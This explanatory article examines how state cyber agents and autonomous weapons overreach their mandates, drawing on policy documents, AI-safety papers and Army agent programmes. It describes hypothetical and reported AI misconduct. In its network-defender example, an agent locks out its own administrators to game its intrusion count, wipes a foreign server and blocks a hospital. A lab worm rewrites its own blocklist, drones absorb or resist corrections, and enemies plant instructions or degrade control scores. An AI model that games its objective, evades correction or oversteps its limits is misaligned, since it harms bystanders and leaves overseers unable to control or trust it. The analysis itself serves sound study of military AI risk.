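# State Cyber and Military Agents That Exceed Their Mandate

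## What it means for a state's autonomous system to exceed its mandate

Armed forces and intelligence services field software and weapons that carry out parts of an operation without a person directing each step. The software breaks into foreign networks or defends the state's own, and the weapons include drones that search an area for vehicles to strike and guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Whoever deploys such a system gives it a mandate, which sets what it may act against, where, for how long, with what effects and for what purpose. A fielded system overreaches when it acts outside its mandate, whatever the cause. Overreach can be as minor as wrongly blocking an email, but the more pessimistic writers think it could start a war that no government ordered.

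A hypothetical case helps distinguish the terms. During a border crisis, a defence ministry installs an AI agent on a military network and tells it to keep intruders out. The agent reads the traffic logs to identify hostile connections and blocks them at any hour. Some weeks later it has (a) blocked a civilian hospital's traffic, (b) struck back at a server in a foreign country and (c) disabled its own administrators' access, because that lowered the number of intrusions on its record. All three actions are overreach, but their causes differ, so a remedy for one may not fix another.

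### Autonomy, and where the human stands

An automated system, such as a firewall that drops every connection from a list of addresses, follows a fixed procedure, so its owner can work out beforehand what it will do. An autonomous system has some latitude in how it reaches its goal, and the amount varies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on the subject at the Pentagon, measure a weapon's autonomy by how much discretion it has in selecting and engaging targets. Such discretion does not require modern AI. They cite the Patriot missile system and the US Navy's shipborne Close-In Weapon System, which since the 1980s have been able to detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human.

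An AI agent, such as the ministry's network defender, is an AI system that uses tools to plan and carry out many steps towards a goal, with little direction between steps. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that the large language models behind today's general-purpose AI would yet add much to a weapon, because a drone's processor needs narrow, well-bounded software. Evidence about cyber agents therefore doesn't apply to weapons, or evidence about weapons to cyber agents, without further argument.

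An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition closely follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American forces, and it excludes software that only recommends targets to a commander. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what the term means. In September 2026, a United Nations expert group in Geneva settled on a characterization based on what a combination of weapons and components is *capable* of doing. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), sees a difficulty in applying this to a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers. The parts that find, confirm and strike a target may change from one attack to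 the next, so it is not always possible to say in advance which parts make up "the system". This also makes it unclear what a mandate for such a network would apply to.

People usually describe human involvement by a person's position relative to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, so an officer clicks before the agent blocks an address. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can intervene. The Pentagon's directive calls a weapon that works this way an operator-supervised system. With a human out of the loop, nobody is in a position to approve the action or stop it in time, as when the agent blocks an address at three in the morning while nobody is watching the screen.

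Official practice is looser than the slogan "human in the loop" suggests. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the earlier version of the department's autonomous weapons directive neither required a human in the loop nor used the phrase. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, the US military's revised targeting doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move humans from "in the loop" to "on the loop". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

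According to a November 2026 explainer from the Turkish outlet Anews, the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. The operator then controls the weapon mostly through its mandate, which is the set of limits placed on it beforehand.

### The five parts of a mandate

For the network defender, the ministry might write the mandate as follows.

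| Part | What the ministry authorises | One way to exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Intruders' connections, accounts and programs | The agent blocks an ally's liaison office |
| Place or network | The ministry's own machines | It changes settings on a telephone company's router |
| Time | The 90 days of the crisis | It goes on isolating machines on day 91 |
| Effects | Blocking, isolating, recording | It erases a disk |
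| Purpose | Keeping the network safe for the forces that use it | It keeps its own record clean at those forces' expense |

Governments are already drafting limits of this kind for weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft by UN experts from December 2025, would have states restrict the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a system can undertake by itself. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the version adopted in September 2026 no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and in November the treaty's member states gave the experts two more years without settling whether the result will be binding.

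The American directive sets firmer limits on time and place. It requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator, or to break off or ask for further input. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, noted that the limit on area was new that year and concluded that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and area. But the directive expressly excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so the limits on an American counterpart of the ministry's agent would have to come from some other order.

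Targets are often harder to specify than they look. A person can name a particular formation of tanks, or can name a class, "tanks", and leave the system to find its members. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair of the Geneva talks distinguished in September 2026 between a group that the people planning the attack have themselves determined and a category within which the system picks the objects. "Hostile connections" is a category, so the ministry has left the system to decide which connections belong in it. An object's classification can also go out of date. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts warships and military radars, which are military by nature, with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but has gone back to carrying only civilians when the weapon strikes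 it. The Committee wants autonomous weapons used only against objects that are military by nature.

Purpose is the hardest part of a mandate to put in writing, because a commander usually takes it for granted. The December draft addresses it indirectly, through a provision that states should ensure a system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning as it operates. Turkey joined the later text on the understanding that it does not preclude autonomous functions, including self-protection, within parameters that a human authorised beforehand. That exception is sensible for a drone that dodges a missile, but it would need careful drafting for the ministry's agent, which could also protect itself, in a narrow sense, by locking out the people who can switch it off.

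A mandate may leave one of its parts unspecified. "Do whatever keeps them out" sets no limit on effects, so, read literally, it would allow the agent to wipe foreign disks. In practice, standing rules of engagement and the law of war fill part of the gap. Under the directive, these two standards and the commander's intent are used to judge whether a use of force is an "unintended engagement." The term covers force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend as targets, and unacceptable collateral damage.

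### Three ways of going too far

In case (a), the agent spreads past its target, reaching someone outside its mandate while doing its usual work. The hospital and the military base share a telephone company. The hospital installs a new scanner that sends large encrypted files abroad every night for specialists to read. The agent mistakes them for stolen data and blocks them at the company's router. It has gone beyond its authorised targets and network, though its purpose has not changed.

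The cause in this version is distribution shift, which occurs when a system is used in conditions that differ from those in which developers trained or tested it. The agent learned from a year of traffic that contained no such scanner. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) described the problem as very widely documented and still unsolved.

Software can also spread because it was designed to. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a user's help, and its payload is the part that does the intended damage. If the agent sent out a clean-up tool that copied itself, the tool would be a worm, and the routine that deletes suspect files would be its payload. The tool might reach the hospital through a shared connection. Its makers could add a scope limiter, a feature that restricts where, when, against what or how often a weapon or payload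 acts. A limiter on the payload could leave the hospital's files intact while the worm kept copying itself through the hospital's machines, so how far a worm spreads and how much damage it does are separate questions. Both questions arise with Stuxnet and NotPetya, the two best-known worms that investigators have traced to states.

**Escalating past the authorised level of force.** In case (b) the agent traces an intrusion to a server abroad and erases the server's disk. This breaks the limit on place, but the breach of the limit on effects is more serious, because the ministry authorised the agent to block intrusions and it destroyed data. The agent may have learned its purpose correctly, since erasing the disk does stop the intrusion, as the ministry wanted. But intruders commonly route their attacks through machines that belong to third parties, so the disk may be a university's. The foreign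 government sees a destructive attack coming from a military network and cannot tell that no officer ordered it.

**Pursuing a different objective.** In case (c), the agent stays on its own network, acts within its 90 days, and uses only a permitted measure, blocking accounts, so it breaks no limit on place, time or type of effect. Suppose the agent logs 40 intrusions in a week, but 12 are false alarms that administrators set off by logging in from unfamiliar places. Locking out the administrators lowers the count to 28 without stopping any intruders.

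Two mistakes could have caused this. If the ministry told the agent to minimise the count, the agent engaged in specification gaming, meaning it met the literal wording of its objective in a way the ministry did not want. The remedy begins with writing a better objective.

The other possibility is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal that training did not distinguish from the intended one. Suppose the ministry never mentioned a count and correctly rewarded the agent for a safe and usable network. If a low count accompanied a safe network in every training exercise, the agent could have learned to pursue either one and earned the same reward. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) says this can happen when training is too uniform to separate the goals, or when a proxy tracks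 the intended goal in training but not in deployment. Shah and colleagues note in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that a system's "goal" in this sense describes its behaviour and does not imply an inner representation of a goal or a desire to pursue it.

These two mistakes look identical from outside because both lock the administrators out. Researchers have deliberately produced apparent cases of goal misgeneralization in the laboratory, but *A Review of the Evidence* judged in 2023 that even there, nobody could yet show conclusively that a system had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

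### Misuse and malfunction

If a general instead orders the agent to cut off the hospital because it treats enemy wounded, the patients suffer exactly as in case (a), and the order may be a crime. But this is misuse, because the agent did what the person in charge of it ordered. Making the agent more obedient would have prevented case (a) but would make no difference here.

The general may have exceeded his own orders. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that it always depends on who holds it and at what level. By that definition, if the general did exceed his orders, the government has lost control of the operation while he still controls the agent. The fault is then in the chain of command, and a software safeguard that made the agent obey the general more faithfully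 would only help him exceed his orders.

An ordinary malfunction is a loss of ability. If a bad update crashes the agent and intruders get in, the ministry's defence has failed, but the agent has not exceeded its limits. Some malfunctions do cause a system to exceed its limits, as the misread scanner traffic did, and the event is then overreach caused by a malfunction. The Pentagon's term "failure" covers coding errors, jamming, decoys, human error and unanticipated battlefield situations, so it is little help in telling one cause from another.

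The right fix depends on why the system exceeded its mandate. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes a system that acts incompetently in new conditions from one that competently pursues the wrong goal, and warns that measures that help with the first can be useless or harmful with the second. Better training on hospital traffic would have prevented case (a), but a better model of the network would help an agent with the goal in case (c) find more accounts to close.

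### Where the views part

One view is that autonomous systems in war will exceed their orders. A second is that command, testing and law can keep them within those orders. A third is that people decide how far an operation goes, and that someone chose or accepted most of the wider harm that observers blame on machines.

The disagreement is about questions that evidence can at least narrow. These include whether Stuxnet and NotPetya went further than their makers intended, whether present AI agents stay within the limits of a cyber task, and whether an enemy's adaptation hides a system's wrongly learned goal until it does damage. People also disagree about whether scope limiters hold after a weapon or payload has been released, and about flash war, the rapid escalation that automated forces could produce by reacting to each other before people can intervene. Every system in a flash war might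 stay inside its own mandate. Secrecy may keep a military from detecting its failures and learning from them, and a commander under attack may be slow to switch off a defence that is misbehaving. The largest question is whether any of this could grow into a global catastrophe, meaning harm to a large share of the world's population or the collapse of its basic systems.

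## The view that autonomous systems at war will outrun their orders

The pessimists' case starts from pressures that any armed force faces in a serious war, and does not depend on careless engineers or on machines that turn against their makers. It has five premises.

1. Competition between armed forces rewards weapons and software that act fast and do not wait for a person.
2. War puts those systems in conditions that no test covered.
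3. Human oversight weakens during the fighting, because enemies jam communications and events move faster than people can follow.
4. When a system makes an error, its operators struggle to recognise it, and stopping the system costs them something they need.
5. The more capable a system is, the more harm it can do outside its mandate.

If the first four premises hold, some fielded systems will exceed their mandates. If the fifth also holds, the harm will grow as the systems improve.

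The claim that some autonomous systems will outrun their orders requires very few failures. If a force fields 2,000 systems and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious overreach during a campaign, the chance of at least one is about 86 per cent, assuming the failures are independent. But failures in copies of the same software are not independent, so the copies might behave well for months and then all fail on the same day. The strength of the argument therefore depends largely on how bad each failure would be.

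### The evidence for each premise

The first premise starts from the delay in controlling a drone remotely, which has to send its pictures to an operator and wait for a command. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that a weapon without this communication link will beat one that keeps it, and will give the enemy no signal to jam or hijack. They cite Bob Work, who said in 2016, as US deputy secretary of defense, that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only where events move too fast for people to react. He conceded that a less scrupulous rival might force it to reconsider.

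According to Klare's (2018) review of Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, Scharre observed that the main reason for building fully autonomous weapons seemed to be the assumption that others might build them. Scharre warned that this could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Chin and colleagues write that the companies selling the tools may have exaggerated the threats.

Two reports from Ukraine suggest that the pressure is real. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, describes them in *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (Homeland Security Newswire). A Ukrainian drone developer said that ten drones without a communications link used onboard AI to find and attack Russian soldiers. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself, because it carried a processor and cameras but apparently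 no antenna. Both accounts come from the Ukrainian side. If accurate, they support the first premise, but they do not show that the drones exceeded their orders, because neither account includes those orders.

Scharre himself is hesitant about this view. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that senior American officers have a healthy scepticism about removing people from decisions, and that armies often change slowly. He expects that large-scale warfare at machine speed, if it arrives at all, will take several decades.

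The second premise has firmer support, because an enemy has reason to do what testers did not anticipate. Altmann and Sauer argue that no one could rehearse an encounter between rival swarms (large groups of drones that coordinate among themselves). Areej notes that an enemy can use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to distort what a system observes. An enemy can therefore cause distribution shift deliberately. Areej adds that a weapon that keeps learning after deployment may drift from the version testers certified, though she says the Ukrainian cases do not show such learning.

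On the third premise, Altmann and Sauer expect people to keep general oversight and make the decisions that can wait a few minutes without losing the battle, while software handles the rest. Missile defences such as Patriot already work this way, and Scharre points out that Patriot was involved in friendly-fire incidents in 2003. Those incidents were real failures of an automated weapon, but Patriot does one narrow job, so they are weak evidence of how often a more general system would fail.

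To support the fourth premise, Scharre compares war with stock markets, where exchanges suspend trading if prices swing too sharply. He sees no way to pause a war in this way. Altmann and Sauer explain that nobody has the authority over states that an exchange has over all its traders.

The fifth premise needs amending because harm depends on what a system can reach as well as on how capable it is. Altmann and Sauer note that the smallest drones could carry only a few hundred grams of payload but still do serious damage if someone aimed them at political leaders or at the antennas of a nuclear command system.

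### Interaction, and objectives that have gone wrong

People who accept these premises fear two different things. Scharre, Altmann and Sauer worry mainly about how rivals' systems will interact, though each may work as its designers intended. In a crisis, two swarms might each misclassify the other's sudden moves as an attack and strike back within a split second, which could start a flash war. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that five language models, playing national decision-makers in simulated conflicts, all tended to escalate at first. Peaceful actions were still more common, and playing a leader in a simulation is very different from controlling a fielded weapon.

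Altmann and Sauer write that the escalation they describe would not occur against an enemy without autonomous weapons. In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), Sauer nevertheless argues that the strategic and ethical risks of unrestrained weapon autonomy outweigh its military benefits.

The other fear is that a system's own objective has gone wrong, which can happen without a rival machine, as with the network defender that locked out its administrators to improve its record. Writers on loss of control take this fear furthest. Chin and colleagues worry that governments are bringing AI into decisions about whether to go to war as well as how to fight one, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an arms race could cause humanity to lose control of AI altogether.

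Observed cases are much smaller. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which an experimental worm found a list of blocked addresses in its own code and rewrote the list without prompting. The worm removed a limit but still pursued its builders' goal of spreading.

The two fears call for different remedies. Better training would not stop two swarms from escalating a conflict while both followed their orders. Altmann and Sauer instead want a treaty that keeps life-and-death decisions with people. Slowing the exchanges between rivals would give people more time to notice that an agent had learned the wrong goal, but it would not correct the agent.

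### Six ways for a commander to lose control of an agent

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes six ways control could fail, and traces each to something that agents built on language models do and older automation mostly does not. A drone that flies between fixed points, for instance, cannot misread an instruction. Sahoo invents a mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing. He uses it to explain two of the failures in detail, but it can illustrate the other four as well.

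*Interpretive divergence* means that the agent understands an order differently from the person who gave it. Suppose a commander asks drones to report military traffic, and the enemy plants a message saying that the local ferry carries troops. The drones then report the ferry as a military target, because the enemy has changed how they interpret a genuine order. This failure has the best evidence of the six. Sahoo cites researchers who compromised real civilian applications by planting instructions in material that a language model would read.

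In *correction absorption*, the agent accepts a correction but replans so that its behaviour hardly changes. In Sahoo's example, a commander tells drones to disregard a false target, and one drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from the target. Sahoo scores the response by dividing the actual change in behaviour by the intended change, which gives 0.4 here. He would certify an agent only if it scored at least 0.6 for moderate corrections and 0.9 for large ones, such as aborting a mission. He derives this failure from theoretical work on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction, and reports no military case.

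The drone ignored the order because of *belief resistance*. Five minutes earlier, the enemy had fed false sensor data to the formation, and three drones had become confident that a valuable target was near the crossing. An agent with a lot of apparent evidence may reasonably trust that evidence over what an operator tells it, and the operator cannot check its reasoning in time. This too is an argument about how we should expect such agents to behave.

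*Commitment irreversibility* builds up through small steps that the agent is permitted to take. A drone moves closer, transmits coordinates and requests artillery support. None of these steps fires a gun, but together they may start a strike that the commander cannot recall. Sahoo proposes scoring every action from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible) and making the drone ask for permission when its total reaches 5, so it would have to ask after ten actions at 0.5. He accepts that older automation has this problem to a limited extent.

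*State divergence* means the operator's picture of the agent is out of date. If the commander believes the drones are still over the near bank and orders them to hold position, the order may keep them over enemy territory. Sahoo proposes that the drones report their state every 15 minutes. This failure depends least on new technology, and he says older systems partly have it too.

The last is *cascade severance*, in which a group of agents stops responding because its members distrust each other. If one drone is deceived and behaves oddly, its neighbours become defensive and less likely to accept corrections, which makes them look suspicious in turn. Each drone's reaction is sensible by itself, but the commander loses control of the formation. Altmann and Sauer fear this kind of interaction between enemies, but here it happens within one side's forces. Sahoo bases this scenario on argument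 alone.

To catch these failures early, Sahoo measures all six and sets a "Control Quality Score" equal to the lowest measure. As the score falls, software outside the agent increasingly restricts what the agent can do. In his example, the score starts at 0.92, drops to 0.64 after the enemy's deception and reaches 0.58 when the drone resists correction. At that point, all the drones may take only reversible actions. The commander then resets the drone's contested beliefs, and the score recovers to 0.86.

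Sahoo attributes the fall to 0.58 to the resisted correction, but his own figures do not support this. The score is the lowest of its component measures, and at that moment the measure for corrections was 0.67 and the measure for the gap in beliefs was 0.58. A perfect mark for corrections would not have changed the score. Taking the minimum also fits poorly with a theory in which failures make each other worse, because it reflects only the worst problem.

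He acknowledges that the measures still need calibration against real agents. He also describes an attack he calls "denial-of-governance", in which an enemy lowers the score so that safeguards disable working drones. That strengthens the fourth premise, since a commander who expects such attacks has a reason to distrust the alarm.

### Smaller wars and poorly controlled systems

Sahoo's commander has a dashboard, trained staff and time to use them. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) consider civil and proxy wars, wars involving smaller states and conflicts with armed groups, where commanders may lack some or all of these. They hypothesize that such conflict increases the expected harm from loss of control, which they define as AI systems pursuing objectives that their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. They argue that conflict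 could raise both the likelihood that a poorly controlled system enters service and the damage it then does.

War could make agents more likely to exceed their mandate because a force that fears defeat has little patience for slow, expensive safety work. It could also increase the damage they do, because a long war drains a fragile state of officials and officers, and the state may hand their intelligence and coordination work to AI. A system with a wrong objective would then have better information and more power to issue commands, while fewer people checked what it did.

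War could also make the failure harder to contain. Outside monitors may get no reliable information from the war zone. If they do see something wrong, they may not be able to tell whether an AI system caused it. Even if they can, there may be nobody with both the authority and the safe access to shut the system down.

Kempkey and colleagues raise several objections to their own argument. Leaders in danger might become more cautious about unpredictable weapons, because a failure could ruin them. Making systems safe might reduce their performance only slightly, and satellite images could make a war zone easier to watch. They are also unsure whether smaller wars would add more pressure than ordinary competition in AI will create anyway.

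They call the hypothesis "the most speculative of the three" in their study, which also covers great-power war and catastrophic terrorism. They put no numbers on it, to avoid false precision, and describe it as "a priority for further work rather than a settled finding". The whole hypothesis depends on smaller powers or armed groups obtaining highly capable AI. They cite two loss-of-control incidents from 2026, one recorded by the UK AI Security Institute and one involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The second occurred during a model evaluation, so it cannot show how much war adds to the risk.

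### The premises that others reject

People who trust command, testing and law can accept that armed forces want speed. They doubt that armed forces want independence whatever the risk, since a weapon that hits its own side is of little use. They also reject what pessimists conclude from the second and third premises. They argue that testers need not foresee every condition if a weapon's limits on area, time and targets hold in unforeseen ones, and that a commander who set those limits before launch still has control when the link is jammed.

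Those who hold that people decide how far an operation goes object to the first and fourth premises. They reject the claim that competition determines the choice, because somebody decides to build a drone without an antenna and somebody else decides to launch it. They also argue that operators who leave a system running after an error may still understand it, since a commander may have seen the error and judged the operation worth continuing despite it. The pessimists could count the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia as overreach only if the drone's mandate excluded those people. Their opponents would first ask who sent the drone and what that person was willing to let it hit.

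## The view that command, testing and law can hold them to their orders

Armed forces delegated lethal authority long before they had autonomous software. A submarine captain out of radio contact may use force without asking anyone, and so may a sentry at a gate. The state controls both through training, rules of engagement and the prospect of a court martial. People who think command, testing and law can control autonomous systems want to treat them in much the same way. They would test a system, give it a narrow job, check its work and give it more to do only once it has done well. They accept that some things may go wrong, but they argue that commanders can keep overreach rare and small and that somebody will answer for it.

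In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer at the US National Security Agency, summarises the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. He writes that a system should be secure, tested before deployment, monitored while it runs and "severable the moment it goes wrong". The memorandum calls for AI that is "steerable", so that people can shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives, and "controllable", so that they can monitor what it does and correct it. An agent that has learned the wrong goal has not been steered well, but its owners could still control it if they noticed in time.

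Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing targets. But he said people must first be confident it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

### The danger of holding back

On this view, declining to field a system is also a risk. Brandon Pugh, the US Army's principal cyber adviser, argued in October 2026 that attackers will use AI whatever rules the United States writes, so its defenders need the same technology. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, complained that the Army defends them at human speed against adversaries that move at machine speed. If an intruder's software took four minutes to spread through a base and the duty officer took fifteen to approve a block, a rule that a person must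 approve every block would let the software spread through the base before it could be stopped.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has made this reasoning policy for weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes his order of 28 September 2026, which tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of getting the information they need, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. According to NDTV, the revised American targeting doctrine goes further and allows that fast wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

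The argument for letting agents act without a person's approval is strongest for defence, where the enemy chooses the moment and waiting can lose the network. It is weaker for attack, because a force that chooses when to strike often has time to get approval. It also depends on the agent being reliable, since an agent that overreacts to an intrusion and cuts off its own side's logistics causes the kind of damage the intruder wanted.

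### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The fullest official statement of this approach is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original in 2012, describes the January 2023 text as its first major update (Scharre 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). The directive's main rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The glossary does not define "appropriate", so the level can vary with the weapon. With a missile defence system, for example, people may exercise that judgment when they decide to switch it on.

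The Department of Defense requires enough realistic testing to give confidence that a weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries", meaning enemies who change their methods to defeat it. Testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, which can appear when a system's parts interact, and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves later. After any software change, they test again to make sure that the critical safety features still work.

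Testers cannot simulate everything an enemy might do, so the directive's limits on time and area matter a great deal, as does its requirement that a weapon stop or request instructions. If the enemy has jammed the weapon's radio, the weapon cannot request instructions and must stop. A drone cleared to hunt radars in a ten-kilometre square for 40 minutes would stop at minute 40 even with a radar in view. But the same rule would not protect a civilian bus inside the square that the drone mistook for a radar truck at minute 12.

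Senior officials review most new kinds of autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. At the first review, the officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. By the second, the developers must have shown that trained operators can understand the weapon and switch it off, and must have a way to monitor changes in its surroundings that could make it fail. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved.

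Some weapons do not go through this review. The main exemption covers human-supervised defences that fire at objects, such as incoming missiles, to protect a base, ship or vehicle. Weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment are also exempt, which would include jammers. In cases of urgent military need, any of the officials who could refuse a weapon at review may instead ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review, and they are most likely to do so in a war.

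The directive aims to limit overreach rather than eliminate it, and armies judge their soldiers by a similar standard. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, and it expressly rules out achieving safety by never engaging targets.

Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the 2023 revision gave officials a clear procedure, with a full-page flowchart, but imposed no major new limits. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the procedure works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review in the seven years since the Pentagon created it. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not discuss individual systems. Developers may have kept to the exempt categories, which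 would be a kind of restraint, or officials may have reviewed some weapons in secret.

### A revision due in September 2026

The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive. No new text seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version is still the one to use, and it is not publicly known what the revision will change.

The memorandum calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and for agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also orders a yearly review of the directive, which would help the rules keep up with the technology but also give officials a regular chance to loosen them. Some of the details may stay secret, because the memorandum also calls for a classified annex.

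Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially alter a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This keeps authority with commanders, in line with the second view, but it also removes an outside party that might have stopped a misbehaving system. Nguyen wants Congress to write the revised weapons rules into law. A Senate panel had approved rules in this area by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

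The directive excludes cyber agents, so none of this would necessarily apply to them. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that several other policies govern cyber systems and that the department saw no need to cover them in this one too. The Army's trial of AI agents therefore falls outside the best-known American rules on autonomy.

### Task Force Lexington and Project Griffin

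Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks those of adversaries, set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build AI agents for its own work. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, has the task force train every agent for a job that a person already does. Agents work, for example, as data engineers or as exploitation analysts, who study how to get into a network and use it. According to TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs*, an agent needs the command's "Job Qualification Readiness" approval before it joins a mission, and about ten people handle the agents' training and technical needs.

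The agents began in a sandbox, a closed copy of a network where mistakes do no outside harm, and now hunt for intruders on the Army's part of the military network. According to MeriTalk (2026), Eubank told a conference on 12 October that each team of agents checks in with its human team every day and that people retrain the agents when necessary. For now, a person remains in the loop for all of the work. The command has since mapped out a Cyber Protection Team, the kind of unit that defends networks, made up entirely of agents.

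Eubank means to relax these arrangements gradually. He said the question for the command was "How do we incrementally reduce the guardrails over time?" At the same conference, according to The Vanguard USA, he said none of the agents "have strayed to this point" and credited the command's "tight framework" for this.

Project Griffin would give agents more to do. The Army wants software that can respond to an intrusion without immediate human action, within limits an operator has set. The Army received 108 proposals in a week, cut them to ten and planned to award two contracts on 16 October. It has not yet decided which responses the agents may carry out. Eubank wondered whether people were ready to let an agent act at all.

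Pugh says that the Army's existing monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90 per cent. For an agent that acts on the alarms, the rate of false alarms matters at least as much. Suppose a network carries a million connections a day, of which 100 are hostile. If the platform caught 90 of those but also wrongly flagged one harmless connection in a thousand, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and an agent that blocked every flagged connection would be wrong more than nine times in ten.

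### How much a clean record proves

Eubank's statement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what the agents will do with more freedom. He runs the programme he described, and the record covers about six months. His staff correct agents that make errors, and the command decides which errors count as straying. If an agent proposed to cut off a hospital and a person checking its work stopped it, the command would probably record a mistake that was caught. The record therefore reflects the supervisors' care as much as the agents' conduct.

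Even an independent count that found no overreach could not rule it out. If agents completed 1,000 tasks without exceeding their mandate, the true rate of overreach could still be about three in a thousand, because at that rate there is a 5 per cent chance of seeing no cases in 1,000 tasks. Over 100,000 tasks, that rate would produce about 300 cases. The calculation also assumes that later tasks resemble the earlier ones, which they would not if guardrails were loosened.

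Someone who favours staged delegation can accept all of this. The command only has to prove that an agent is ready for the next small permission, not that it is safe with full freedom. It then watches the agent closely, because new problems are likely to appear soon after a permission is granted. The defence ministry in the earlier example might at first let its network defender only recommend blocks. Next, the agent could block addresses on the ministry's own machines for an hour at a time, with an officer reading the log each morning. Later, it could disable accounts. If it had learned to protect its record instead of the network, it would start locking out administrators soon after receiving that last permission, while people were watching and could restore the accounts.

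Testing an agent in stages works well where mistakes show quickly and people can undo them. It helps much less with an action such as erasing a server abroad, where the first mistake may already be an international incident. Retraining complicates it too, because the agent's earlier record no longer fully applies after the change. Peacetime tests also lack a determined enemy, so an agent could pass every stage with a fault that appears only under serious attack.

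The comparison with human operators also has limits. A new recruit knows without being told that he should not wipe a hospital's records, and he fears punishment if he does. An agent may lack that common sense, and a court martial cannot deter it. Accountability can still work, but only by influencing the people who deploy the agent and decide how far to trust it.

### Who sets the pace

Staged delegation requires that an agent or weapon move up a stage on the basis of results, but American policy is currently pressing for speed. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, complaining that war was changing "faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The team building it, Project Agincourt, has until 1 October 2027 to bring it to an initial working state.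 A memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) sets a 7 January deadline for nominating a commander. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

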